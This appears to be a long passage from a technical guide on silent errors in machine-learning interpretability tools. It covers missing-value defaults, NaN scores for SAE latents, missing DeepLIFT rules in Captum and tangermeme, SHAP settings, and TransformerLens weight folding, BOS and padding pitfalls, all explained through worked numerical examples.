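Shadrach (2023) formally proposed that the project reverse this default across the library, because it "can cause NA values to be silently dropped". In *ENH*, a later feature request, tehunter (2025) asked for a warning whenever grouping drops a missing label. The documentation for version 3 still lists the old default.

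scikit-learn's imputers, which fill gaps in a model's input data, remove any column that has no values at all. The manual's example has two columns, the first of them empty, and the output has one. This is harmless for prediction, since an empty column contains no information. But suppose a researcher later attaches the original list of column names to a chart of attributions. Every name after the missing column would then be one place out, and the chart would credit each input with its neighbour's importance. An option keeps the empty column and fills it, usually with zeros.

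Filled inputs also receive attributions as if someone had measured them. In the toy model from earlier, with output 3a + 2b, suppose b is missing and the software fills in its average of 1. An attribution relative to zero assigns 2 to b, although nobody knows what b was. The imputers can add a column that marks which values they filled, but this is off by default. If a researcher trains the model with this column, the model may use it, and an attribution can then show how much a prediction depended on a value being missing.

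The table lists these defaults as documented in September 2026, except for the last row, which comes from an undated manual page for scikit-fingerprints, a library for machine learning on molecules. That page, *skfp.metrics.auroc score*, describes a setting that lets the user choose between an error, NaN and a fixed number when only one class is present.

| Library | Situation | Default | Alternative |
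|---|---|---|---|
| pandas, version 3 | Missing label when grouping | Drops the row | Keep missing labels as a group |
| scikit-learn, development version | Input column with no values | Drops the column | Keep it, usually filled with 0 |
| scikit-learn, development version | Record of which values it filled | None | Add marker columns |
| Inspect, from UK AISI | Unreadable verdict from a judge | NaN, left out and counted | A custom scorer |
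| scikit-fingerprints | AUROC with one class | NaN, ignored in cross-validation | Raise an error, or enter a number such as 0.5 |

### When a fill-in is right

scikit-learn recommends simple fills, such as a column's mean, as a strong starting point when the goal is prediction, and reports that more elaborate methods often add little. That advice concerns inputs, where a poor guess matters only if it makes the predictions worse. A missing interpretability score is an outcome, and the average of the outcomes is the result itself. The same manual page warns that "silently dropping samples whose outcome y is unknown biases the analysis".

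There is a good case for scoring a latent as zero when it was active in the test passages but the judge, working from the description, predicted no activation on any token. The correlation is 0/0, but the description was tested and gave the judge no useful information, which is what a correlation of 0 means. Skipping such latents would also reward bad descriptions. If three latents score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.40. If the third latent's description becomes so vague that the judge predicts no activation, skipping that latent raises the mean to 0.55.

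None of this applies when a request to the judge crashed or timed out, because no test took place. A score of zero would measure the server's reliability. If a second attempt also fails, it is reasonable to leave the latent out of the average and count it as excluded, provided the failures are unrelated to the latents. They may be related if, for example, requests with the longest descriptions are the ones that time out. For dead latents, the choice depends on the purpose of the average, as discussed earlier.

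One table can contain scores that are undefined for different reasons. In the example with five latents, suppose one of the two undefined scores occurred because the judge predicted no activation anywhere, and the other because a request crashed. The first should count as 0 and the second should be left out, which gives a mean of (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0)/4, or 0.375, with a coverage of four out of five. Nobody can calculate this from a file that records both scores as NaN, so the program has to save the reason for each one when it happens.

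## Layers and settings an attribution tool does not recognise

When an attribution tool has no rule for one of a model's layers, it often applies a general rule instead. This substitution is harder to notice than an undefined score, which appears as NaN, because every input still gets an ordinary-looking number. It happens with DeepLIFT, a 2017 attribution method that several widely used libraries implement.

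### DeepLIFT's rule

DeepLIFT compares an input with a reference, such as a blank image or a shuffled DNA sequence, and divides the change in the model's output among the input features. A simpler method would use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. In a linear layer the gradient is the same everywhere, so multiplying it by the change in the input gives exactly the change in the output. In a non-linear layer, the gradient at the actual input can be very different from the average slope between the reference and the input. DeepLIFT therefore replaces the gradient with that average slope:

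multiplier = (output − reference output) / (input − reference input)

The program works backwards through the model and combines these multipliers as it would combine gradients. It then multiplies each feature's result by the change in that feature.

To do this, a library has to identify which layers are non-linear. Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch models, has a table of 12 layer types, including ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and max pooling. tangermeme, a library for analysing models of DNA, has a similar table. If an operation isn't in the table, tangermeme treats it as linear and leaves the gradient unchanged, as its *Tutorial A3* explains.

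The table below shows what this assumption does to two simple functions when the reference is 0 and the input is 3.

| Function | True change | Gradient at 3 | Attribution from the gradient | Attribution from DeepLIFT's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 9 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| min(x, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The square is steeper at 3 than anywhere between 0 and 3, so the gradient-based attribution is twice the true change. The second function stops rising at 1, so its gradient at 3 is zero and the input's attribution is zero. The convergence gap is 9 for the square and −1 for the second function.

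Errors like these can change which feature looks most important. Suppose a model computes a² + 4b, with both inputs equal to 3 and both references equal to 0. The true contributions are 9 from a and 12 from b. If the library has no rule for squares, a gets 18 and b still gets 12.

The tutorial shows the effect in a real network by switching off the rule for ReLU in Beluga, a model that predicts chemical activity along DNA. This raises the gaps from less than 0.001 to between about 2 and 12.

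### A DNA motif that disappeared

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* runs the same DeepLIFT calculation in tangermeme and in an earlier version of Captum. The model is a BPNet, a network that reads 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts where a protein will bind, in this case GATA2. The developer inserted AGATAAG, a short pattern (or motif) to which GATA2 binds strongly, into a random sequence. The references were 20 shuffled copies of that sequence.

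One of the model's two outputs predicts the total amount of binding. For this output, both libraries gave the same attributions to within rounding error (differences of about 10⁻⁷).

The other output is a profile of 1,000 scores, one for each position. DeepLIFT explains a single number, so a small custom layer multiplies each score by its softmax probability and adds up the results. Neither library had a rule for this layer. The gaps rose to between about 0.7 and 1.4, and tangermeme issued a warning that they were too high.

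To add the missing rule, the developer first registered the whole piece of extra code as non-linear. The program crashed because the rule needs a layer whose input and output are the same size. The developer then registered only the part that does the multiplication, and the gaps fell to about 10⁻⁷.

With AGATAAG, the corrected plot still highlighted the motif, but the attributions were much lower. The developer then tried GATAA, a weaker version, which stood out from its surroundings before the correction but no longer appeared after it. The model's predictions support the corrected plots, since the predicted profile had two clear peaks for AGATAAG and at most a slight bump for GATAA. A biologist who saw only the uncorrected GATAA plot could have concluded that the model had recognised a binding site.

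Captum produced the same uncorrected attributions. Its only warning was a routine one about temporary changes to the model, which appears on every DeepLIFT run. Captum had no option for adding a rule, so the developer edited the table in its code, and the gaps were then close to zero.

The developer writes that missing warnings have "almost certainly" led users to calculate attributions incorrectly. The demonstration covers only one model and two motifs, so it doesn't show how many users did so. It also comes from the developer of an alternative library, but anyone can check the code and the gaps.

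### What Captum's code does now

Captum's older design could apply rules only to layers defined as separate objects, so it missed calculations written directly into the model's code, such as `x * y`. Its source code from June 2026 also intercepts many individual operations while the model runs, including squares, minimums and maximums, softmax, multiplication and division. As a result, both functions in the table above now get the right attribution.

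For a product, Captum now multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's two values. If x rises from 1 to 3 and y from 2 to 4, the product rises from 2 to 12. The change in x gets 2 × 3 = 6 and the change in y gets 2 × 2 = 4, which add up to the true change of 10. Ordinary gradients would assign 8 and 6, or 14 in total.

The custom layer in the GATA2 demonstration consists of a softmax and a product. Captum now has rules for both, so the silent error should be gone in that example, but confirming this would require rerunning the notebook.

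The code still uses the ordinary gradient for any operation that isn't on the list, and it issues no specific warning. The list includes squares but not cubes, so for x³ with the same reference and input, the attribution is 81, while the true change is 27.

Some of the missing operations are common in language models. One is SiLU, the activation function in the Llama and Qwen models, which multiplies x by its sigmoid. If x goes from 0 to −2, SiLU falls by 0.24, but the ordinary gradient gives an attribution of +0.18, which has the wrong sign. If a programmer writes SiLU out as `x * sigmoid(x)`, Captum applies its rules for sigmoid and multiplication and gives −0.24. The attribution therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the model, even though the predictions are the same. The list also omits PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation and its fused attention routine, so the choice of attention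 code at loading matters here too.

Users may not have the newer code, because the latest release listed by piwheels' *captum* is 0.9.0, from April 2026, two months before the code's date. A researcher can check an installed copy by searching `deep_lift.py` for `_DeepLiftTensorOpMode`, the part that intercepts individual operations.

Captum's documentation is out of date. Its *FAQ* still states that DeepLIFT doesn't work properly with non-linear functions written directly into the code, and its *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* warns that the library changes gradients only for "a small set of non-linearities". Someone who read these pages would have known to look for a problem, but the attributions themselves show no sign of it.

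A tool can recognise a layer and still produce wrong attributions if its rule for that layer is wrong. Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init* reproduces a 2020 discussion in which a BERT user followed advice to define softmax as a separate layer so that Captum would recognise it. The gap between the summed attributions and the change in the model's output went from −1.9 to about −12 million. A Captum developer rebuilt the problem in a tiny model and found that the attributions added up only when softmax used the same rule as other activation functions instead of its own. Captum's 2026 source code uses the same calculation for all of them.

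### How the gap can mislead

The convergence gap exposed the error in both the GATA2 and BERT examples, but it can also be large when the attributions are right or small when they are wrong.

A program can raise a false alarm when it corrects the attributions before calculating the gap. DNA models represent each letter as four numbers, one of which is 1 while the others are 0. Researchers usually adjust DeepLIFT's multipliers because one letter at a position rules out the other three. The adjusted values no longer need to add up to the change in output. In the GATA2 notebook, Captum calculated the gap after this adjustment and reported values between about −2.3 and −3.8 for correct attributions. Captum's documentation warns that its gap may not be meaningful with a custom adjustment, while tangermeme calculates the gap before adjusting.

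Averaging can also cause a false alarm when researchers run DeepLIFT with many references, as they often do. For x² with an input of 3, the correct multiplier is 3 for a reference of 0 and 4 for a reference of 1. If the library returns only the average, 3.5, a researcher who uses it to check each reference separately will find gaps of 1.5 and −1 between the attribution and the change in output, even though both original multipliers were correct.

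Averaging signed gaps can hide an error because positive and negative gaps cancel out. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* suggests averaging the gaps for each input, but its line of code keeps their signs, so gaps of +2 and −2 would average to 0. Taking absolute values first, as tangermeme does, gives an average of 2.

Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in a different order from ordinary processors (CPUs), which changes the rounding. For the total-binding output, the gaps were below 2 × 10⁻⁷ on a CPU and as high as 9 × 10⁻⁵ on a GPU. The attributions showed no systematic difference. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers reduced the gaps to below 10⁻¹⁵ on both processors. According to tangermeme, a missing rule usually produces gaps above 0.01, while rounding errors are mostly below 0.001. In doubtful cases, a researcher can rerun a few examples on a CPU or with 64-bit numbers,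 and if the gap shrinks to almost nothing, rounding was the cause.

How much a gap matters depends on the scale of the model's output, so a fixed threshold isn't enough. tangermeme recommends comparing the gap with the prediction. When the predictions for the input and the reference are close, it is better to compare the gap with the difference between them. If the model predicts 5.000 for the input and 4.999 for the reference, a gap of 0.0005 is only 0.01% of the prediction but half of the change that the attributions are supposed to explain.

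Attributions can be wrong even when the gap is exactly zero. Suppose a model computes a² + 9 × min(b, 1), with both inputs at 3 and both references at 0. Each term contributes 9, for a total change of 18. A library with no rule for either operation assigns 18 to a and 0 to b, so the gap is zero even though both attributions are wrong.

The gap also doesn't show whether the reference was a good choice. When the tutorial used a single shuffled sequence, several letters inside a known motif got an attribution of zero because the shuffled copy happened to have the same letters in those positions, but the attributions still had to add up. Using more references solved this, but they have to be suitable, and tangermeme's developer doubts that anyone knows which kind is best.

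### Other tools and unlisted layers

SHAP, another popular attribution library, has a "deep explainer" based on DeepLIFT. A user in the forum thread *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model* ran it on an image classifier and saw two warnings:

- `unrecognized nn.Module: Flatten`
- `unrecognized nn.Module: AdaptiveMaxPool2d`

The run then stopped with an error about the size of a value. Another user replied that the explainer treats layers it does not recognise as linear. Flatten is linear because it only rearranges numbers, so that warning was harmless. The second layer picks the largest value in each region of an image, which is not a linear operation. The two warnings have the same wording, so a user needs to know what each layer does to tell which one matters.

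SHAP's `check_additivity` setting is on by default. It compares the sum of the attributions with the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background data, a set of reference examples that the user supplies. In the versions that introduced this check, the run stops if the two differ by more than 0.01. This protects users much better than reporting the difference only when they request it. The check can still miss errors that cancel between background examples, and 0.01 is a loose tolerance for a model whose outputs are about 0.01. The manual page for the deep explainer doesn't mention unrecognised layers.

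Guided backpropagation's attributions don't have to add up to a known total, so checking their sum can't reveal an error. The method passes gradients backwards through the network and sets negative ones to zero at each ReLU, according to Captum's documentation. If a model computes 2 × ReLU(a) − 3 × ReLU(b) and both inputs are 1, the ordinary gradients are 2 and −3, and guided backpropagation should give 2 and 0. But if the programmer wrote ReLU as a function call instead of a separate layer, Captum doesn't detect it and returns 2 and −3. The same happens throughout a model that uses a different activation function, such as GELU or SiLU. In both cases, the user gets ordinary gradients labelled as guided backpropagation. Users can test for this by calculating the ordinary gradients too. If the two results are identical on a large network, Captum probably didn't apply the ReLU rule.

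Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the model's output backwards through its layers, using a rule for each layer to set how much each input receives. If Captum's version has no rule for a type of layer, it raises an error saying that the user must choose one. This is inconvenient for users with unusual models, but it prevents Captum from silently using a different method. The check covers only layers defined as separate objects, because a function call creates no layer object for Captum to check.

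When a model uses the same layer more than once, Captum may raise an error or silently leave out some of the uses. LRP has raised an error since Captum 0.6.0, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, and DeepLIFT's code also has an error message for reused layers. But according to Captum's FAQ, when a researcher asks for attributions to the layer itself, the result generally covers only its last use. If the model applies the layer three times, the result then omits the first two uses.

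Influence functions raise a similar coverage problem, although they assign importance to training examples and not to input features. They estimate how the model's error on a test example would change if a particular training example had slightly less weight. The formula is

influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ t

where g and t are the gradients of the error on the training and test examples with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes how the gradient of the training error changes as the parameters change. The release notes for Captum 0.8.0 point out that the calculation may use only a subset of the parameters. All other parameters then contribute nothing to the score. In a simplified case where the contributions of different layers just add up, suppose the included layers contribute +2 and the omitted ones −3. The tool reports +2, while the full score is −1.

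Kronfluence, a library for estimating how training examples influence large models, handles only linear and convolutional layers. Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 uses its own layer type, called Conv1D, for nearly all of its linear calculations, so Kronfluence's example script for GPT-2 first converts these layers to a supported type. Without that step, the only supported layer is the final one, which turns the residual stream into next-token scores. The program could still return influence scores, but they would ignore the attention and MLP weights. Listing the included layers next to the scores would make this easy to see. Checking the scores is much harder, because it requires retraining the model without some of the examples.

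The table summarises what each tool does by default.

| Tool | At a layer it doesn't list | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT in Captum | Uses the ordinary gradient | No specific warning; the gap only on request |
| DeepLIFT in tangermeme | Uses the ordinary gradient | A warning if the gap is too high |
| SHAP's deep explainer, on PyTorch models | Treats it as linear | A warning that names the layer, and a check of the sum |
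| Guided backpropagation in Captum | Uses the ordinary gradient | No specific warning |
| LRP in Captum | Stops | An error |
| Kronfluence | Leaves out its parameters | Scores for the remaining layers |

### Settings the user leaves out

A missing setting can change the method too. SHAP's tree explainer, for models made of decision trees, has two ways to work out what the model would predict without a given feature. If the user supplies background data, the explainer fills in the feature with values from those data. If not, it follows both branches wherever the tree tests that feature, and weights them by how many training examples went each way. In version 0.47, the default setting, "auto", makes this choice.

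The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a tree predicts 10 if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. It tests a first, and then b if a is 1. Of 100 training examples, 45 have both features at 1, 45 have both at 0, five have only a at 1, and five have only b at 1. The average prediction is 4.5, so the attributions for an example with both features at 1 should add up to 5.5.

| Method | Attribution to a | Attribution to b | Sum |
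|---|---|---|---|
| With the training examples as background data | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Without background data | 4.75 | 0.75 | 5.5 |

The two features play the same role in the model and in the data, and the first method gives them equal credit. The second gives *a* over six times as much credit as *b*. When the explainer is given that *a* is 1, it follows that branch, where 90 per cent of the training examples also have *b* at 1, so *a* gets much of the credit for *b*. If the tree had tested *b* first, the two values would be swapped. Checking the sum doesn't reveal the difference, because both rows add up to 5.5.

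Some researchers prefer the second method because it partly accounts for correlation between features. It is also useful when the training data are no longer available. But a reader who sees "SHAP values" in a paper can't tell which method produced them unless the paper mentions the background data or the setting.

SHAP's kernel explainer, which works with any model, replaces random groups of features with background values, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear regression whose coefficients become the attributions. Before the final fit, it can select a limited number of features and give all the others an attribution of zero. Since version 0.47, it has kept ten features by default. Earlier versions defaulted to "auto", which selected features by a statistical criterion if the program had tried less than 20 per cent of the possible groups, and otherwise kept them all.

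Selection makes an explanation easier to read and can reduce noise when only a few features matter, but it works badly when many features matter equally. Suppose a model adds up 20 inputs, each of which raises the output by 1. With the default setting, ten of them get an attribution of about 2 and the other ten get 0. The explainer forces the attributions to add up to the full change of 20, so the sum again looks correct. On a chart, the ten dropped inputs look the same as inputs that have no effect. A researcher can turn selection off by setting `l1_reg` to 0, or raise the limit to 20 and see whether the zeros remain.

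## Changes made to a model when it is loaded

Attributions and SAE scores also depend on how the software loaded the model. TransformerLens long processed weights by default, mainly by folding normalisation layers into neighbouring weights and centring other weights around zero. This processing leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so a researcher who checks only the predictions won't notice it.

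### Folding and centring

A transformer normalises the residual stream before each block and again before the final step. In LayerNorm, the version GPT-2 uses, this takes four operations on a vector x₀:

x₁ = x₀ − mean(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ / √mean(x₁²)

x₃ = x₂ × w

x₄ = x₃ + b

The model learned the weights w and biases b in training, and each entry of x₂ has its own weight and bias. A linear layer with matrix W and bias B comes next and computes x₄W + B. If W_ln is the matrix with w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

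x₄W + B = (x₂W_ln + b)W + B = x₂(W_ln W) + (B + bW)

The software can therefore store

W_eff = W_ln W and B_eff = B + bW

and discard w and b. As the developers of TransformerLens point out, the model only ever uses the product of the two matrices, so there is little sense in studying them separately. Folding can't remove the division in the second operation, because the divisor is different for every token.

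Centring removes the mean from everything that a model's components write to the residual stream. The mean never affects the result, because every component that reads from the stream subtracts it first. TransformerLens also centres the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the stream into logits (one score for each possible next token). This does not change the model's probabilities, because softmax, which computes them from the logits, gives the same answer when every logit shifts by the same amount.

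A third change affects attention heads. A head averages vectors from several tokens using weights that add up to 1, so a constant added to every vector is added unchanged to the average. TransformerLens moves these constants into a single bias for the whole layer. This changes the stored output of each head but not the output of the layer.

### A model with two numbers

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the vocabulary has two tokens, and the final vector is (5, 1). Subtracting the mean gives (2, −2), and dividing by 2 gives (1, −1). With w = (2, 1) and b = (0, 1), the normalisation layer outputs (2, 0). If the unembedding has rows (1, 0) and (1, 2) and no bias, the logits are 2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (1, 2) = (2, 0).

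Folding changes the rows to (2, 0) and (1, 2) and adds a bias of (1, 2). The logits are now (2, 0) − (1, 2) + (1, 2), which is (2, 0) again. Centring then changes the vector in the stream to (2, −2) and the logits to (1, −1).

Suppose also that someone trained an SAE on the original model, and one of its latents computes 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, with negative results set to zero.

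| | Original weights | Folded and centred |
|---|---|---|
| Vector in the residual stream | (5, 1) | (2, −2) |
| Length of that vector | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Output of the normalisation layer | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Activation of the SAE latent | 3.8 | 0 |
| Logits | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probabilities | 88% and 12% | 88% and 12% |

The latent looks inactive in the processed model, although the SAE and the text are the same. The effect is usually smaller in a real model, where the mean is one of hundreds or thousands of directions. Even so, an SAE needs activations in the coordinates it was trained on.

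Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so centring the stream would change their predictions. In the example, before applying the weights, RMSNorm would turn (5, 1) into (1.39, 0.28), but the centred (2, −2) into (1, −1). Comments in the source code that TransformerLens published in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) include an instruction for developers to turn off one form of centring for RMSNorm.

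### When the processed weights are the right ones

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component contributes to a token's logit by multiplying what the component wrote to the stream by that token's column of the unembedding. In the example, the vector and the folded bias each contribute 1 to the first token's logit of 2. The folded column (2, 1) gives the vector's correct contribution, 2 − 1 = 1. The original column (1, 1) gives 1 − 1 = 0 because it leaves out the normalisation weights.

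TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends processed weights for direct logit attribution and original weights for matching the Hugging Face model's logits. A script written for processed weights will still run on original ones, but its attributions may be wrong.

Even with folded weights, the method is an approximation, because it keeps the divisor from the original run. Suppose one component wrote (1, −1), half of the centred vector (2, −2). With the divisor fixed at 2, the method attributes half of the vector's contribution to that component. But if the researcher removes the component and normalises again, the remaining (1, −1) is divided by 1 instead of 2, and the logits don't change.

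Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, direct logit attribution differed from the recalculated effect by 49 per cent of the average effect size (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 66). They then removed LayerNorm by gradually replacing the divisor with a constant during further training, and the error fell to zero. A control model that had the same amount of further training but kept LayerNorm had an error of 58 per cent.

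### Settings that no longer match the model

Loading can also cause problems for models without LayerNorm. Hugging Face's standard GPT-2 code requires normalisation layers, so one published version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm keeps the layers but cancels out their division. It sets ε, the constant that LayerNorm adds under the square root, to 10¹² and the weights to 10⁶, so the layer divides by about a million and then multiplies by a million. TransformerLens replaced this ε with its own value on loading, which restored the real division but kept the multiplication by a million, unless the user reset ε by hand.

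Users can instead replace the normalisation layers with ones that do nothing. The model then predicts correctly, but its configuration still lists LayerNorm until the user sets `normalization_type` to `None`. An attribution helper function, `apply_ln_to_stack`, uses that setting rather than the layers themselves, so it tries to rescale components that the model no longer rescales. With a stored divisor of 2, it would halve a component's attribution. Checking the model's predictions wouldn't reveal this error, because the model doesn't call the helper to make them.

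### Current defaults

The older loading class, HookedTransformer, still folds and centres by default. TransformerBridge, which version 3 introduced in April 2026, does neither. The developers plan to remove the older class in the next major version.

| Loading call | Weights | Logits compared with Hugging Face's |
|---|---|---|
| `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` | Folded and centred | Shifted by a constant at each position |
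| `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing` | Original | The same, if the rebuilt model is accurate |
| `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers` | Original | The same |
| TransformerBridge, then `enable_compatibility_mode()` | Folded and centred | Shifted by a constant at each position |
| As above, with `no_processing=True` | Original, with the older names for recording points | The same |

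Compatibility mode overwrites the weights, and the only way to get the originals back is to reload the model. If a researcher turns it on halfway through a notebook, activations stored before that point are in different coordinates from those stored after it.

The older class also has fallbacks for models it can't process fully. It doesn't fold the normalisation weights of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs. For OLMo 2, which normalises after each block instead of before it, the class doesn't fold these weights or centre the stream. If a model caps its logits, the class leaves the unembedding uncentred, because a cap affects large logits more than small ones and a constant shift would no longer cancel out. In each case it logs a warning and continues. As a result, a study that loads GPT-2 and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, with the same line of code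 compares a folded model with an unfolded one.

### Rebuilding a model or wrapping it

HookedTransformer rebuilds each architecture in its own code. According to the notes for version 2.9.0 in TransformerLens' *Releases*, several models now behave more like Hugging Face's versions than they did before. Anyone repeating an older study may therefore need the exact version of the library that the study used.

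TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's own code and uses an adapter for each architecture to find the parts that researchers want to record. Larson describes a new set of tests that compare each adapter's outputs with the original model's. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing*, the older class's acceptance tests are suspended because of a fault in the testing system, so changes to that class go in "essentially untested at the acceptance level".

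NNsight, another library, has always wrapped the original code. Its users have to deal with Hugging Face's inconsistent names, such as `model.transformer.h` for the list of layers in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` for the same list in Llama. nnterp, which Dumas built on top of NNsight, gives the parts of these models standard names. A researcher can write `model.layers_output[5]` for either model and get an array of activations, whether the original layer returns an array or a tuple.

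nnterp runs four checks when it loads a model:

- that each part's output has the expected shape
- that attention weights add up to 1, if the user has asked for them
- that changing an activation changes the model's output
- that skipping layers preserves causality, so that a change affects only what comes after it

These checks caught the change in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, described earlier, on the day of its release. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs can remain. For example, a model with folded weights passes all four checks.

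In compatibility mode, several of TransformerBridge's recording points, such as `blocks.0.hook_attn_in`, normally return the residual stream before normalisation. For models that normalise after each block, such as OLMo 2, the same names return the stream after attention. A plot comparing OLMo 2 with GPT-2 under one of these names would therefore compare two different stages of the calculation.

### Attention routines, precision and hardware

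Fast attention routines save memory by not storing the full table of attention weights. A researcher who wants those weights has to use a slower routine, usually called "eager". In nnterp, the user requests this with `enable_attention_probs=True`, so the switch isn't silent. The two routines perform the same calculation in a different order, so their results should differ only by rounding, though Dumas doesn't measure the difference. Access to the weights depends on the names of variables inside Hugging Face's code, so a new release can break it.

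One method in Inseq, a library for computing attributions for text-generating models, didn't work with PyTorch's fast attention routine. Until the developers fixed this, users of models such as Gemma had to choose another routine when loading the model. Inseq's list of changes also includes a bug in its attention code that turned some zeros into NaN, which made measured values look missing.

HookedTransformer loads models in 32-bit precision by default. Many users choose a 16-bit format to save memory, and folding then multiplies the weights and rounds them again. In that case, the loader logs a warning that recommends leaving the weights unprocessed.

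Rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models. If two experts score 1.000 and 0.999 for a token, a small rounding error can send the token to the other expert, whose output may be quite different. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that logit errors in half-precision tests of Mixtral had a standard deviation of about 0.002 relative to the default model. The developers suggest skipping the weight processing or using higher precision.

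Hardware can cause much larger errors. pbalogh, in *MPS (Apple Silicon) backend produces silently incorrect model outputs*, ran GPT-2 small in TransformerLens on a Mac's GPU, using a prompt from the name task described earlier. The difference between the logits for the two names had the opposite sign from the difference on a CPU, so the model appeared to prefer the wrong name, and there was no error or warning. mistovek016, in *[Bug Report] Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'*, got strings of repeated Chinese characters from two Qwen models on a MacBook, but not on a cloud GPU.

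A reversed preference is harder to notice than nonsense text because it could pass for a finding about the model. The developers have since added a comment to the relevant function in HookedTransformer stating that a Mac's graphics processor "may produce silently incorrect results". Users see the comment only if they read the documentation or the code. The loader doesn't choose this processor by default, so the problem affects people who select it themselves.

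### An extra BOS token

By default, TransformerLens adds a BOS token to most models' text prompts because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant, and the developers found that results are usually better with the BOS token. Since version 2.9.0, the Bloom models have been an exception. The library doesn't add the token when a researcher supplies token IDs instead of text, so the same prompt can be one token longer in one script than in another.

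The extra BOS token moves every other token along by one. In "The capital of France is", counting from zero, "France" is at position 3 without a BOS token and at position 4 with one. A script that always reads position 3 gets the activations for "of" when the BOS token is present.

Some tokenisers add a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token themselves. TransformerLens checks for this and avoids adding another, but it doesn't check whether the text already begins with a BOS marker. Formatted chat prompts for some models do, so those models receive two BOS tokens. A similar error occurs when a researcher tokenises the two halves of a prompt separately and leaves the default BOS setting on, which puts a BOS token in the middle. Comments in the code warn about this mistake, but the software shows no message when it happens.

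### Padding in batches

A model can process several texts at once only if they have the same length, so software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. A mask has to stop real tokens from attending to the padding. If the padding is on the left, the software also has to correct the position numbers, or a text with four padding tokens in front of it will start at position 4 instead of 0.

wangkuiyi, in *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, ran into the position problem with GPT-2. The model normally continued "Hello, my dog is cute" with a remark about whether the dog was a puppy. With four padding tokens on the left and a correct mask, it repeated the word "hello" instead. A reply pointed out that the position numbers also needed correcting.

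The damage from a missing mask depends on the model. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 padding tokens in front of prompts and deliberately let ten models treat them as real input. With four or more, answer quality fell sharply in both Llama 2 models and a small Qwen model, and the activations of these three models also moved furthest from their usual values. When asked whether it was human, the smaller Llama 2 model answered normally with four padding tokens, gave an empty reply with eight, and produced nonsense with 16. Newer Llama models changed less, and Gemma models kept their quality throughout and sometimes scored higher. A researcher working with Gemma could therefore have the mask wrong and see nothing unusual in the answers.

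HookedTransformer calculates the attention mask when it processes a left-padded batch from the beginning, but not when a researcher starts from a later layer, for example by feeding in stored activations. The researcher then has to supply the mask, as documented. Otherwise, the later layers treat the padding as text, and no warning appears.

Users have also found that prompts gave different results in a batch than alone, as louislichen describes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*. A proposed patch to TransformerLens fixed this for left padding, but the problem came back in circuit-tracer, a library that replaces a model's MLPs with more interpretable substitutes and traces how their parts influence one another. louislichen suspected that circuit-tracer changes a padding or mask setting, but nobody had confirmed the cause. When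 HookedTransformer generates text, it now always pads batches on the left, and it calculates a mask even for a single prompt so that both cases use the same code.

Hugging Face's transformers library warns about padding on the wrong side during text generation, but the warning could also appear when nothing was wrong. *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* corrected this and made the library's text-generation tool choose left padding automatically. Some users may have learned to ignore the warning because of such false alarms.

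### Telling rounding from a real error

Small differences between two runs are normal. As with the convergence gap, repeating a few examples in higher precision is a good way to test whether rounding caused them. Higher precision shrinks rounding differences but doesn't change the effect of a wrong mask or a shifted position.

A researcher comparing a processed model with Hugging Face's version should compare probabilities, not logits. For example, the logits (2, 0) and (1, −1) give the same probabilities because the two numbers in each pair differ by 2. If all the logits at a position differ between the models by the same amount, centring explains the difference.

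A change in the most likely token doesn't prove that something is wrong. In *Bug Report*, atbolsh tested Google's Gemma 4 12B in 16-bit precision on a prompt with an image. Without padding, "I" and "The" tied as the most likely first word, with logits of 27.25. Adding padding typically moved the most affected logit by about 0.5, which is enough to break such a tie. A different first word can then lead to a different answer.

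atbolsh tried 13 amounts of left padding, with the padding correctly masked. For 12 of them, no logit moved by more than about 0.7. With seven padding tokens, one moved by 40, and the most likely token became a special marker for audio, although the prompt contained no sound. Rounding can't explain a jump of that size at one length when the lengths on either side are fine. atbolsh later found that the error occurs when the padded length is one more than a multiple of 32, as with the 289 tokens here, and Google reproduced it. Prompts without an image were unaffected.

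No warning appeared in this case, and the decoded answer didn't show the audio marker. The model still named the right colours, but it gave a list of rectangles instead of the sentence the user had asked for, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. A researcher who compared one padded prompt with its unpadded version would probably have missed the error, so a range of lengths is worth testing.

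A loaded model can make the same predictions as the original but have different activations. Before using a published SAE, a researcher can therefore compare a few activation vectors at the chosen layer with those from the code used to train the SAE. The vectors in the two-number example, (5, 1) and (2, −2), differ by far too much for rounding to explain.

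## Reproducibility failures in machine-learning analysis code

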